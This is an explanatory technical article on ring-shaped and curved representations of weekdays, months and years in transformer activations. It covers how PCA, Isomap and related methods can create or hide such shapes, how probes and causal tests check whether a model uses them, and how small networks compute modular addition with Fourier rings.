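# Rings and ordered curves in transformer activations: how they are found, and how to tell whether the model uses them

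## Background: activations as points in space, and what a ring could mean

Rings and ordered curves are geometric patterns that researchers find inside large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. As such a network processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for every word, which can serve as the coordinates of a point. Plotted on a page, the points for the seven days of the week often lie around a loop in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. The months tend to do the same. Years, which do not repeat, more often lie along a bent curve whose ends do not meet.

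Researchers study these patterns as part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out how a trained network gets from its input to its answer. Rings interest them because calendar arithmetic is cyclic. For example, two days after Saturday is Monday. A network that represented the days as points on a ring could in principle find the answer by moving around it, but a picture of a ring is weaker evidence that a given network does this than it may seem.

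### From a sentence to a cloud of points

This report is about transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work for readers with no training in machine learning. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a starting vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has two parts. Attention lets a token take in information from earlier tokens but not later ones, and a multilayer perceptron, a simpler network, processes each token separately. A last step turns the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks the next token using those probabilities.

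Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the vector at any depth equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. It may hold hundreds of numbers per token in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. LLaMa-7B, one of the two models in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025), has 4,096 numbers per token and 32 layers. The list of numbers for one token at one layer is an *activation*.

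Researchers treat each activation as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions and look at distances, angles and directions among activations, because its individual numbers need not mean anything on their own. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotated the whole space, and the model's weights to match, the model would behave the same way.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) gave models 49 prompts ending in phrases like "Two days from Monday is", one for each combination of the seven weekdays and the numbers one to seven. If a researcher records the activation at the weekday's token after the same layer for every prompt, the result is a cloud of 49 points, seven for each day. Because a token can't attend to later tokens, the activation at "Monday" can contain information about the "Two" before it but not about the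 "is" after it. The model produces its answer at "is", so it has to move information about the day to that position to use it.

The seven Monday points differ because the number words differ. Their average is the *centroid* for Monday. Averaging cancels much of what varies from prompt to prompt and keeps what the Monday prompts share, which is why most pictures of weekday rings show seven centroids. But averaging also hides the scatter, so seven centroids can form a ring even when the points for different days overlap so much that nobody could tell the day from a single point.

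### Drawing the points

Researchers can't plot 4,096 dimensions directly, so they reduce them to two, usually with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA moves the origin to the average of all the points, then finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. The first two directions become the axes of the plot. Seven centroids always fit into a flat space of six dimensions, so PCA finds at most six directions for them, and a plot of two leaves out up to four.

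A PCA plot is a projection, so it can make distant points look close together. A spiral staircase seen from directly above looks like a closed circle, though its top and bottom steps are far apart. In the same way, a plot could show Sunday and Monday as neighbours when a third direction separates them. Ning and colleagues also caution that PCA assumes large variance marks meaningful structure, which may not be true, and that a few activations of unusual length can obscure the pattern among the rest. Other methods, such as Isomap, which measures distance along chains of near neighbours, follow curves better but have their own faults.

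### Reading the weekday off an activation

A *probe* is a small model that predicts some property from an activation, such as which day the prompt mentioned. The researcher trains it on some activations and scores it on others. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews what such scores can and cannot establish. A probe may memorise which word goes with which label, so researchers often train a second probe on randomly shuffled labels and report the gap between the two scores.

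For a ring, the probe returns a position on a circle. We number the days from k = 0 (Monday) to k = 6 (Sunday) and give day k the target point (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)). The seven targets are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. The probe is the linear map that brings the activations as close as possible to their targets.

In thousands of dimensions, seven centroids are almost always linearly independent, so some linear map sends them to any seven targets exactly. A map can therefore place the days around a circle in any order, even one that starts Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Tuesday. Testing the map on new prompts would not reveal the problem, because a new Monday activation lies near the other Monday activations and the map sends it to nearly the same place. Engels and colleagues guard against this overfitting by reducing the activations to five principal components before they fit the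 circle, which leaves the map too little freedom to fit every order. Comparing how well the calendar order and shuffled orders fit is a more direct check.

Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They let researchers search for rings without choosing a concept in advance. A ring would appear in the dictionary as a group of similar directions that together cover one plane.

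### Why a week does not fit on a line

Much of this research starts from the *linear representation hypothesis*. In its simple form, the hypothesis is that each concept has one direction in the space, and that how far an activation extends along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. An activation is then a weighted sum of such directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all the features a network uses have this form, from a weak version, in which some do. A single good counterexample is enough to refute the strong version but not the weak one, which is hard to refute at all.

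The days of the week are an obvious place to look for a counterexample. Every day has two neighbours in the week, but the two end points of a line have only one neighbour each, so any arrangement on a line must break the cycle somewhere. If the days run from Monday at 0 to Sunday at 6, six of the seven steps from one day to the next have length 1, but the step from Sunday to Monday has length 6. Reordering them as Monday, Sunday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Friday, Thursday keeps days that are consecutive in the week within 2 of each other, but it makes Saturday and Sunday the closest days to Tuesday. Spacing the days evenly around a circle of radius 1 avoids both problems, though it requires a second dimension. Each day is then 0.87 from the days next to it, 1.56 from those two steps away and 1.95 from those three steps away.

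How far this undermines the hypothesis depends on what "linear" means. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah acknowledges that an earlier, influential definition conflated two claims. The first is that features are one-dimensional. The second is that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, so different features combine by addition and a feature grows stronger by scaling up. Olah considers the second claim deeper, and a ring in a flat plane can satisfy it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, also treat a feature that occupies a plane as compatible with linearity. A weekday ring is therefore evidence against the idea that each concept corresponds to one direction, but most linear methods still apply.

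### Changing an activation and watching the answer

A probe cannot show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov attributes this to the fact that researchers train the probe after the model is finished, and the model's own task plays no part in the probe's score. For example, if a probe is applied to the activations after layer 10, deleting every later layer would not change its score. It is also unsurprising that a probe can find the day at the token "Monday", since the model looks up a different starting vector for each word. To learn whether the later layers use the day, the researcher has to change the activation and see what happens to the output. The three common ways of doing this are all *causal tests*.

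*Patching* replaces an activation with one from another run. The researcher runs the model on "Two days from Thursday is" and saves the activation at "Thursday" after some layer, then runs "Two days from Monday is", puts the saved activation in place of the one at "Monday", and lets the remaining layers finish. If the answer changes from Wednesday to Saturday, the swapped activation carried the day that the model went on to use. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that patching can test either whether an activation is enough to restore a missing behaviour or whether the behaviour breaks without it. A positive result on one test does not imply a positive result on the other. Swapping the whole activation also swaps any differences between Thursday and Monday that lie outside the ring's plane, so a test of the ring itself must swap only the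 part that lies in that plane.

*Ablation* removes part of an activation, here by replacing the activation h with h − Ph, where P is the projection onto the ring's plane. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) applies this operation to directions found by a probe. A gentler variant replaces Ph with its average over all days, which moves every weekday to the centre of the ring. If the model needs the ring, it should no longer be able to identify the day. If it still answers "Wednesday", it may not use the ring, or another part of the network may have compensated for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda describe such backup components, which become active only when the usual ones fail.

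*Steering* pushes an activation in a chosen direction. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the common method of averaging the activations of two groups of examples, subtracting one average from the other, and adding the difference while the model runs. Adding the Tuesday average minus the Monday average at the Monday token should change the answer from Wednesday to Thursday. The same vector does not move every day forward by one, because on a ring the step from Thursday to Friday points 154 degrees away from the step from Monday to Tuesday. Adding it to Thursday gives a point well outside the circle, at an angle between Wednesday and Thursday. To move any day forward by one, the researcher has to rotate the activation about the ring's centre by a seventh of a turn, which is steering along a curve.

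Yao and colleagues explain why a direction found by a probe is not automatically a good one to steer along. A probe direction turns an activation into a number, while a steering vector is a displacement. Stretching the coordinates of the space changes the two in different ways, so the best direction for reading the day from an activation may be a poor one for changing it.

### Five claims about a ring

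When a paper shows a ring of weekdays, readers may take it as evidence for any of the following claims, each stronger than the one before.

1. The shape is in the activations. The days lie in a ring in the full space, and the plotting method did not produce it. To support this, a researcher can check the distances before any flattening (is Sunday really closer to Monday than to Wednesday?) and see whether the ring survives a change of method or of prompts.

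2. The day can be read from the position on the ring. Here the individual activations matter more than the centroids. A probe restricted to the ring's plane should name the right day for prompts it has not met, and the calendar order should fit better than shuffled orders do.

3. Changing the position on the ring changes the answer. Moving the activation from Monday's place to Thursday's, with the rest of it held fixed or averaged out, should give the answer for Thursday. This takes a causal test, and one aimed at the ring's plane alone.

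4. The model computes with the angle. A successful swap leaves open what the later layers do with the position they receive. They might add an angle for "two days" to the angle for Monday. They might equally treat the seven positions as seven labels and look up the answer in what amounts to a table of 49 entries, and such a table would respond to every swap in the same way. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024) draws this line in general terms: patching shows that an activation has a causal link to the output, and it takes a stronger test to show what role the activation plays. For a ring, that means finding the parts of the network that do the turning.

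5. Points between the known days mean something. Seven dots in a circle do not make a continuous loop, even if the plot joins them with a line. Olah's example in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* is "midnight on Tuesday": if a model places it between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence of a continuous representation. One can also put an activation in the gap by hand and look at the answer. That experiment is harder to interpret, because ordinary text may never produce an activation there, and the model's response to it may have little to do with how it normally handles days.

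## How Isomap turns activations into a map, and where it misleads

A PCA plot can make distant points look close together. Isomap, which Joshua Tenenbaum, Vin de Silva and John Langford published in 2000, instead estimates the *geodesic distance* between points, which is the length of the shortest path that stays on the shape the points form. It then draws a map whose distances roughly match these estimates. The geodesic distance between London and Sydney, for example, is measured along the Earth's surface rather than straight through its interior.

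Researchers found most of the published weekday and month rings with PCA, not Isomap. Isomap is still a useful check on PCA because the two methods fail in different ways. Its arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand for seven weekdays or twelve months, and doing so shows that much of a ring's neat appearance comes from the method.

### The procedure for one layer

Suppose a researcher wants a map of the months inside a language model.

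1. Choose a token position and a layer, for example the token that names the month, after layer 10. The last token of the prompt is another option, but the activation there may already contain the model's answer as well as the month in the question.
2. Run the prompts and record one activation for each. Either keep every prompt as its own point or average the prompts for each month into twelve centroids.
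3. Decide whether to centre or normalise. Subtracting the overall average shifts all the points together and leaves every distance unchanged, so centring makes no difference to Isomap. Dividing each activation by its length does make a difference, because distances then depend only on the angles between activations. This keeps a few unusually long activations from dominating.
4. Build a graph. Find the k nearest neighbours of each point by straight-line distance, and join the point to each of them with an edge as long as that distance. A variant joins every pair of points closer than some radius ε.
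5. Find the shortest path through the graph between every pair of points, and enter its length in a table D. Neighbours keep their straight-line distance, while distant points get a sum of short hops.
6. Double-centre the squared distances: B = −½ J D² J. Here D² is the table with each entry squared separately, and J = I − (1/n)11ᵀ is the matrix that subtracts averages, with n the number of points.
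7. Take the eigenvectors of B with the largest positive eigenvalues. On axis p, the coordinate of point i is √λₚ times the i-th entry of the p-th eigenvector, where λₚ is the eigenvalue.

Steps 6 and 7 are an older method, classical multidimensional scaling (classical MDS), which turns a table of distances into coordinates. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, explain why the formula works. The squared distance between xᵢ and xⱼ is |xᵢ|² + |xⱼ|² − 2xᵢ·xⱼ. The first term is constant along a row of the table of squared distances and the second down a column, so subtracting the row and column averages (and adding back the overall average) removes both. If the average of the points is at the origin, multiplying the result by −½ gives the inner product xᵢ·xⱼ. The eigenvectors of a table of inner products give the coordinates of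 the points, up to a rotation or reflection.

An eigenvector of B is a list of numbers that B only multiplies by a constant, called the eigenvalue. A large eigenvalue means that the points spread widely along the corresponding axis. A negative eigenvalue means that no arrangement of points in flat space, in any number of dimensions, can reproduce the distances in D exactly (Adams, Blumstein and Kassab, 2019, *Multidimensional Scaling on Metric Measure Spaces*).

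When k is at its maximum, n − 1, every point is a neighbour of every other, so the direct edge is always the shortest path and D contains ordinary straight-line distances. Isomap then becomes classical MDS, which gives the same picture as PCA. Lowering k makes the map depend more on chains of hops between neighbours.

### Twelve months, worked through

In a graph that joins each month only to the months before and after it, with every edge of length 1, January is 1 from February, 2 from November and 6 from July. The squared distances in January's row are 0, 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36, 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1, with an average of 12.17. Every row and column has the same average, so double-centring amounts to subtracting 12.17 from each squared distance and multiplying by −½. January's entry with itself becomes 6.08, with February 5.58 and with July −11.92.

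The twelve eigenvalues of this table are 44.8, 44.8, 6, 6, 3.2, 3.2, 0, −3, −4, −4, −12 and −12. The two largest are equal, and plotting their eigenvectors against each other puts the months at equal intervals around a circle. Those two eigenvalues make up 83% of the sum of the positive ones.

By contrast, twelve points in a row, one step apart, have a single non-zero eigenvalue, 143, which is the sum of their squared distances from the middle of the row. A map with one axis therefore reproduces every distance exactly.

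The ring's map does not reproduce its distances. Neighbouring months come out too far apart and opposite months too close together:

| Steps apart in the graph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance on the map | 1.41 | 2.73 | 3.86 | 4.73 | 5.28 | 5.46 |

No flat map can remove the distortion entirely, however many dimensions it has. April is 3 steps from both January and July, which are 6 steps apart, so it has to be at the midpoint of the straight line between them. October is also 3 steps from both, so it has to be at the same midpoint, but April and October are supposed to be 6 steps apart.

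### Why the eigenvectors are sines and cosines

Each row of the ring's table is the row above it shifted by one place, which makes the table a circulant matrix. Suppose we multiply it by a cosine wave that goes around the year a whole number of times, with the value cos(θi) at month i. The months m steps before and after month i have the same weight in the table, and cos(θ(i + m)) + cos(θ(i − m)) = 2 cos(θi) cos(θm). The factor cos(θi) comes out of the sum, so the result is the original wave times a constant, which means the wave is an eigenvector.

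The same calculation for the sine wave of the same frequency gives the same constant, so the eigenvalues come in pairs. *Multidimensional Scaling* (2019) also derives this property for evenly spaced points on a circle. The cosine and sine together are called a *Fourier mode*, and plotting one against the other traces a circle. If distance keeps growing with separation around the ring, the mode that completes one cycle a year has the largest eigenvalue, and its cosine and sine are the first two axes.

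This argument also applies to PCA on centroids whose straight-line distances depend only on how many months separate them, because it doesn't require graph distances. A neat circle in an Isomap or PCA plot may reflect only this symmetry in the similarities.

Isomap discards even more information about the original shape. In *Rehabilitating Isomap*, Trosset and Büyükbaş (2020) place 200 evenly spaced points around a rectangle 0.1 wide and 0.9 high, and 200 more around a circle with the same perimeter. Distances along the two outlines are identical, so classical MDS draws the same circle for both, with a radius of about 0.45 instead of the original circle's 0.32. There are 100 positive eigenvalues and 99 negative ones, and the first two axes hold 81% of the positive total. A round ring in an Isomap plot is therefore evidence that the activations form a loop, but not that the loop is round.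 To find out whether a model stores the month as a sine and a cosine, a researcher has to go back to the original activations.

Trosset and Büyükbaş dispute a common view that Isomap should only be used on shapes that unroll into a flat region without holes. They see Isomap as a way to represent distances along a shape, and consider a circle a sensible picture of a loop even if it does not recover the loop's original outline.

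The axes after the first two are easier to misread. Adams and colleagues show that as the number of points on the ring grows, their coordinates approach √2 (cos θ, sin θ, ⅓ cos 3θ, ⅓ sin 3θ, ⅕ cos 5θ, ⅕ sin 5θ, …). On the third and fourth axes, the points therefore go around a smaller circle three times for each turn around the first. In the twelve-month example, January, May and September land on the same spot on this smaller circle. This pattern follows from forcing a ring's distances into flat space, but a researcher who found it in an Isomap plot might think the model had a separate feature with a period of four months.

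### One wrong edge

Suppose instead that the twelve points lie along an open curve that bends round until its ends are as close to each other as any two neighbours. Isomap chooses neighbours by straight-line distance, so it joins the ends. This false edge cuts the distance between them from 11 to 1 and makes the table of distances the same as the one for a ring. The pair of 44.8s then replaces the single eigenvalue of 143, and Isomap shows the open curve as a ring. The same error can occur with a curve of years whose two ends bend towards each other.

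Isomap can also make the opposite error and draw a real ring as an open line. Suppose the months do form a loop, but the gap between December and January is slightly more than twice as wide as the others. With k = 2, the nearest neighbours of December are November and October, and those of January are February and March, so no edge crosses the gap and Isomap draws an open line. With k = 3, an edge joins December to January, and Isomap draws the same activations as a closed ring.

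*The Isomap Algorithm and Topological Stability* (Balasubramanian and Schwartz, 2002) criticised Isomap mainly for this fragility. Balasubramanian and Schwartz used the "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled into a spiral, which Isomap's inventors had used to demonstrate the method. With 1,000 points and a neighbourhood radius of 5, Isomap unrolled the sheet correctly. They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 2% of the shortest side of the box around the data. At the same radius, some edges now connected one layer of the roll to the next, and the map came out badly folded. A very small radius would avoid these connections but might break the sheet into pieces. They argued that choosing the right radius requires already knowing the shape that Isomap is supposed to find.

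Tenenbaum and colleagues replied that the critics had tested only one radius. At the same noise level, a radius between 4.3 and 4.6 gave a correct map. They also proposed a way to find such values without knowing the shape. For each radius, they measured the share of points outside the largest connected piece of the graph and the *residual variance*, the share of the variation in graph distances that the map does not reproduce. They then looked for a stable range. For the noisy roll, the residual variance was 0.25 at a radius of 5 but stayed at or below 0.01 between 3.5 and 4.6. The method worked with noise of up to about 12% of the gap between layers with 1,000 points, and up to 20% with 2,000.

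The reply is convincing for a Swiss roll with a thousand points. It is less reassuring for weekdays, because there are only seven of them, however many prompts a researcher collects. Isomap's mathematical guarantee has the same limitation. The guarantee is that graph distances approach the true geodesic distances as points fill in the shape, but more Monday prompts mostly add points near Monday and don't fill the gap to Tuesday.

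You can sometimes find a false edge directly by counting how many of the graph's shortest paths pass through each edge, as in *Using Betweenness Centrality to Identify Manifold Shortcuts* (Cukierski and Foran, 2008). An edge that jumps between two layers of a Swiss roll has a very high count. But on an evenly spaced loop of twelve months, every edge has the same count, so this method can't distinguish the false edge from the eleven real ones.

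### Seven centroids and forty-nine prompts

With seven weekday centroids, k can only run from 1 to 6, which is too few values to find a range over which the map is stable. At k = 1, the graph may split into pairs or short chains. At k = 2, an evenly spaced ring gives the desired graph, with each day linked only to its two neighbors. At k = 4, the same ring has direct edges between 14 of the 21 pairs of days, so only seven distances depend on hops. At k = 6, every pair has a direct edge and the map is the PCA plot.

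Small values of k can also produce a ring when the data contain none. Random points in thousands of dimensions tend to be almost equally far from one another. For seven such centroids, classical MDS would give six nearly equal eigenvalues, and no two axes would stand out. With k = 2, however, tiny differences in distance determine which days become neighbours. If the edges happen to form a single loop, the graph distances are those of a perfect seven-day ring, and Isomap produces an almost regular heptagon. The eigenvalues are then 8.4, 8.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0, −1.8 and −1.8, with each step given length 1. The error would show only if the days were in the wrong order around the ring.

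Using individual prompts instead of centroids gives more points but can disconnect the graph. Engels and colleagues' weekday prompts provide 49 activations, seven for each day. If each day's points form a tight cluster, the six nearest neighbours of any point are the other points for that day. For any k up to 6, the graph then has no links between days, and the distance from one day to another is infinite. Raising k to 7 links every point to another day, but Monday and Tuesday may link only to each other, which leaves them cut off from the rest of the week.

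Two remedies are common. Tenenbaum and colleagues keep only the largest connected piece of the graph, which would discard six of the seven days if each day formed its own island. Software can instead add edges between the islands. If it adds the shortest possible edge between every pair, the days end up roughly at their straight-line distances from each other, and the map resembles the PCA plot again. In either case, readers of the plot need to know how many islands there were and whether they were dropped or joined.

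### When a straight order looks bent

Curves can also appear in a plot when the underlying quantity runs from low to high. Statisticians call this the *horseshoe effect*, and it occurs in both PCA and classical MDS. It tends to arise when the distance between items grows with their dissimilarity at first, then levels off. For example, the activations for 1900 might be closer to those for 1910 than to those for 1950, but almost as far from those for 1950 as from those for 1990.

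Diaconis and colleagues worked out the mathematics of this pattern after finding it in 2005 votes of the United States House of Representatives. They compared 401 members over 669 roll calls and defined the distance d between two members as roughly the share of votes on which they disagreed. They then replaced d with 1 − e^(−d), which is close to d when d is small but flattens out as d grows. Classical MDS in three dimensions produced two horseshoes, one for each party. A member's position along the horseshoe mostly matched how liberal or conservative they were.

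Their model of a single horseshoe places n points at equal intervals along a line. With the exact distances, classical MDS would return the line. With the flattened distances, the first two eigenvectors are approximately sin(3.67(i/n − ½)) and cos(6.39(i/n − ½)), with eigenvalues of about 0.07 and 0.02. The first rises along nearly the whole line, while the second is low at both ends and high in the middle, so plotting one against the other gives an arch. Position on the line determines both coordinates, so the second axis does not measure a second property of the points.

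Someone looking at a plot of months or years could therefore mistake an arch for most of a ring. The eigenvalues help to distinguish them, since an even ring has two equal leading eigenvalues, while the first eigenvalue of this arch is nearly three times the second. The distance between the ends also helps, because the first and last values on a ring are neighbours, while in the model of Diaconis and colleagues the two ends are further from each other than either is from the middle. Isomap can straighten an arch because it adds up the short distances, which are the informative ones, but only if no edge joins the two ends.

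### Other ways of drawing the neighbours

de Silva and Tenenbaum, in *Global Versus Local Methods in Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, divide methods of this kind into two families. Isomap is global, because it tries to preserve the distances between all pairs of points, including distant ones. Local methods try to preserve only the relations among neighbours.

The two that appear most often in plots of activations, t-SNE and UMAP, mainly preserve neighbour relationships. t-SNE converts distances into probabilities that points are neighbours, then arranges the points on the page to match those probabilities. UMAP builds a weighted neighbour graph and lays it out by pulling linked points together and pushing others apart. Both are good at showing that Monday prompts resemble one another, but they are less reliable guides to the overall arrangement, because either can cut a ring into arcs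 or leave large gaps that correspond to nothing in the activations. The result may also change with the starting positions and the settings, so a single plot is weak evidence.

Diffusion maps are closer to Isomap. They use a random walk from neighbour to neighbour and treat two points as close if walks starting from them tend to reach the same places. Because this averages over many paths, a single false edge usually does less damage than in Isomap, where any shortest path may take it. An evenly spaced ring again gives a circulant matrix, so the leading coordinates are a cosine and a sine.

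### Checking a ring

The simplest check is to remake the map at every reasonable k and report all the results. A ring that appears at k = 3 but disappears at k = 4 and k = 5 probably depends on one or two edges. Residual variance can help compare the maps, but we should not expect it to reach zero for a ring. Even the perfect twelve-month graph leaves about 0.05 because its map is distorted.

A second measure is *trustworthiness*, which Jarkko Venna and Samuel Kaski introduced in 2001. It asks whether points that are neighbours on the map were also neighbours before. For neighbourhoods of m points,

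T(m) = 1 − [2 / (nm(2n − 3m − 1))] × Σ (r(i, j) − m).

The sum covers every pair in which j is one of the m nearest neighbours of i on the map but not in the original data. The term r(i, j) is the rank of j among the original neighbours of i. A score of 1 means the map has introduced no false neighbours. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) used Isomap to study emotions and chose the k that gave the highest trustworthiness. This choice depends only on neighbourhoods, not labels, so it cannot favour the order a researcher hopes to see.

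Trustworthiness drops only slightly when a map gets wrong whether the ends of a curve meet, which is the error that matters most here. If twelve points on a straight line are wrongly drawn as a ring, then with m = 2 the only false neighbours are the two end points, each originally eleventh in the other's ranking. Each rank exceeds m by 9, so the sum is 18 and the score is 0.91. Drawing a real ring as a line scores 0.98 or 0.99, depending on how ties are broken. A companion measure, continuity, counts original neighbours that the map has separated, and it drops to 0.91 for this second error. Neither measure would detect that Isomap had wrongly joined the ends of a bent curve if those ends were close in straight-line distance, because the false edge would then connect two true neighbours.

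Comparing Isomap's map with one from PCA or classical MDS helps show whether a ring depends on the neighbour graph. If both maps show the days in the same cyclic order, it does not. If the ring appears only in Isomap, the researcher should look at which edges produce it. If it appears only in PCA, the closed loop may be a projection of something like a spiral.

*Persistent homology* tests for a loop without drawing a map. It joins every pair of points closer than some threshold, fills in a triangle wherever three points are all joined, and records when loops appear and close as the threshold rises. If the twelve months are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, a loop appears at a threshold of 0.52, when neighbouring points join. It lasts until 1.73, when points four steps apart join and triangles such as January–May–September close the hole. A loop that lasts through a wide range of thresholds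 is unlikely to be an accident. Seven points give a narrower range, from 0.87 to 1.95. An open curve with its ends close together also produces a loop, which begins when the threshold reaches the width of the opening. The method ignores labels, so a ring with the days out of order, such as Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Tuesday, would give the same result.

We should compare a ring's order with what chance would produce. Seven days can be arranged around a circle in (7 − 1)!/2 = 360 orders, if we ignore starting point and direction, so a random arrangement would follow the calendar 1 time in 360. For twelve months, the chance is 1 in 11!/2 = 19,958,400. A correctly ordered month ring therefore needs some explanation other than luck, though that explanation need not be that the model uses the ring.

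The weekday figure of 1 in 360 applies only if the researcher fixed the layer, the pair of axes and k beforehand. A researcher who searches for the ring in a model with 32 layers and six axes per layer has 15 pairs of axes to plot in each layer, or 480 plots in total. If the plots were independent and the days fell at random in all of them, the chance that at least one showed the calendar order would be about 74%. The true figure would be lower, because each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so plots from neighbouring layers are not independent.

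Researchers can turn this comparison into a test by shuffling labels at either of two stages. Shuffling the seven day names on a finished map leaves the points where they are and tests only the order, and the p-value can't be lower than 1 in 360. Shuffling the labels of individual prompts before averaging them destroys the real groups. Rerunning the whole procedure then shows how often it produces rings from shuffled data. If it often does, a ring in the real data means little until the researcher has checked its order.

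The last check uses prompts that weren't used to choose the settings. PCA can project a new activation onto its axes, but Isomap has no built-in formula for placing one on an existing map. So the easiest approach is to divide the sentence templates in half, choose the layer and k on one half, and build a new map from the other. The days should appear in the same order, with two leading eigenvalues of similar size. Splitting by template is better than splitting by prompt, because two prompts that differ only in a number word may have nearly identical activations at the weekday's token.

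## Small networks trained on modular addition: a ring with a known algorithm

The checks described so far can show that activations form a ring, but not that a network calculates with it. The best evidence that a network can calculate with a ring comes from small transformers trained only on modular addition. Researchers used the weights of such networks to work out a formula for the whole computation, then tested the formula by removing parts of the network.

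To add two numbers modulo p, you add them as usual and subtract p if the result is p or more. Days of the week work this way with p = 7. If Monday is 0, then Saturday is 5, and two days later is 5 + 2 = 7, which becomes 0, or Monday. The network receives each number as a separate token, not as a quantity. Each token has its own starting vector, or *embedding*, which is random before training. Nothing initially places 5 between 4 and 6, so any ring in the embeddings comes from training.

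### The ring appears as the network generalises

Researchers usually train the network on some of the possible pairs and test it on the rest. Small networks often get every training pair right early on but fail on the others, then learn to answer those too after much more training. This delayed success is called *grokking*.

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, trained a transformer with 256-dimensional embeddings on addition modulo 53. While the network could answer only the training pairs, neither PCA nor t-SNE showed any structure in the embeddings. Once it could also answer all the remaining pairs, PCA showed the embeddings arranged in a circle.

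Liu and colleagues used a simpler network to explain why structure would help. This network adds the two embeddings and passes only their sum to the later layers. Suppose the task is ordinary addition and the embeddings of 5 and 9 have the same sum as those of 6 and 8. A network that has learned 6 + 8 = 14 must then answer 14 to 5 + 9, even if it has never seen that pair. They predicted the simpler network's accuracy from such matching sums, and the predictions matched the real accuracy well. For the transformer, their only evidence was when the circle appeared. They also cautioned that PCA may miss structure, which makes it hard to show that a network generalises only when structure is present.

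### From two angles to one answer

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one such network uses its rings. Their main network, which adds modulo 113, is a one-layer transformer with four attention heads, 128 numbers per token and 512 neurons in its multilayer perceptron. Its input is "a b =", and it gives its answer at the equals sign. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it began to answer the rest correctly after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

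The embeddings contain several rings, each with its own frequency k. On the ring with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, so counting from 0 up to 113 takes you around the ring k times. Nanda and colleagues found six rings of noticeable size in the embeddings, but the later parts of the network made significant use of only five, those with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

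The numbers on these rings are not in counting order. At frequency 14, the neighbours of 0 are 8 and 105, because eight steps of 14 make 112, one short of the 113 in a full turn. A weekday ring with frequency 2 would run Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday. It would fail a check for calendar order, but a network could use it for weekday arithmetic just as well.

For each frequency, the proposed algorithm has three steps:

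1. The embeddings supply cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Attention and the multilayer perceptron combine them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. The output weights give each candidate answer c the score
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

The network then adds the scores from all its frequencies. A cosine is largest at an angle of zero, so the c that equals a + b modulo 113 gets the highest total.

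Step 2 is the difficult one because it multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, while most operations in a transformer only add. Attention can multiply because it scales the information it brings from a token by a weight that depends on the tokens. In two of the four heads, both the weight and the information are mainly waves of the same frequency, so their product gives the terms in the formula. The other two heads mostly make the rings larger.

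### A worked example with seven numbers

Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. The sum is 9, so the right answer is 2. At the lowest frequency, each step is a seventh of a turn. The number 5 is at (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 is at (−0.90, −0.43). The formulas in step 2 give

cos: (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22
sin: (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97

(calculated before rounding). The point (−0.22, 0.97) is exactly where 2 sits on the ring. The candidates then score as follows:

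| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Frequency 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The right answer has the highest score at every frequency, so one frequency would be enough in exact arithmetic. But at frequency 1, the answers 1 and 3 score only 0.38 lower. Different wrong answers come close at each frequency, and when the scores are added across frequencies, the right answer's total is 3.5 higher than that of every other answer.

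The benefit is greater with 113 numbers, where the closest wrong answers on a single ring score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer, and a tiny error could put a wrong answer first. At frequency 14, the closest wrong answers are off by 8, but at frequency 35 those same answers score −0.99. If all five of the network's frequencies counted equally, an answer off by 8 would total 1.40, against 5 for the right one.

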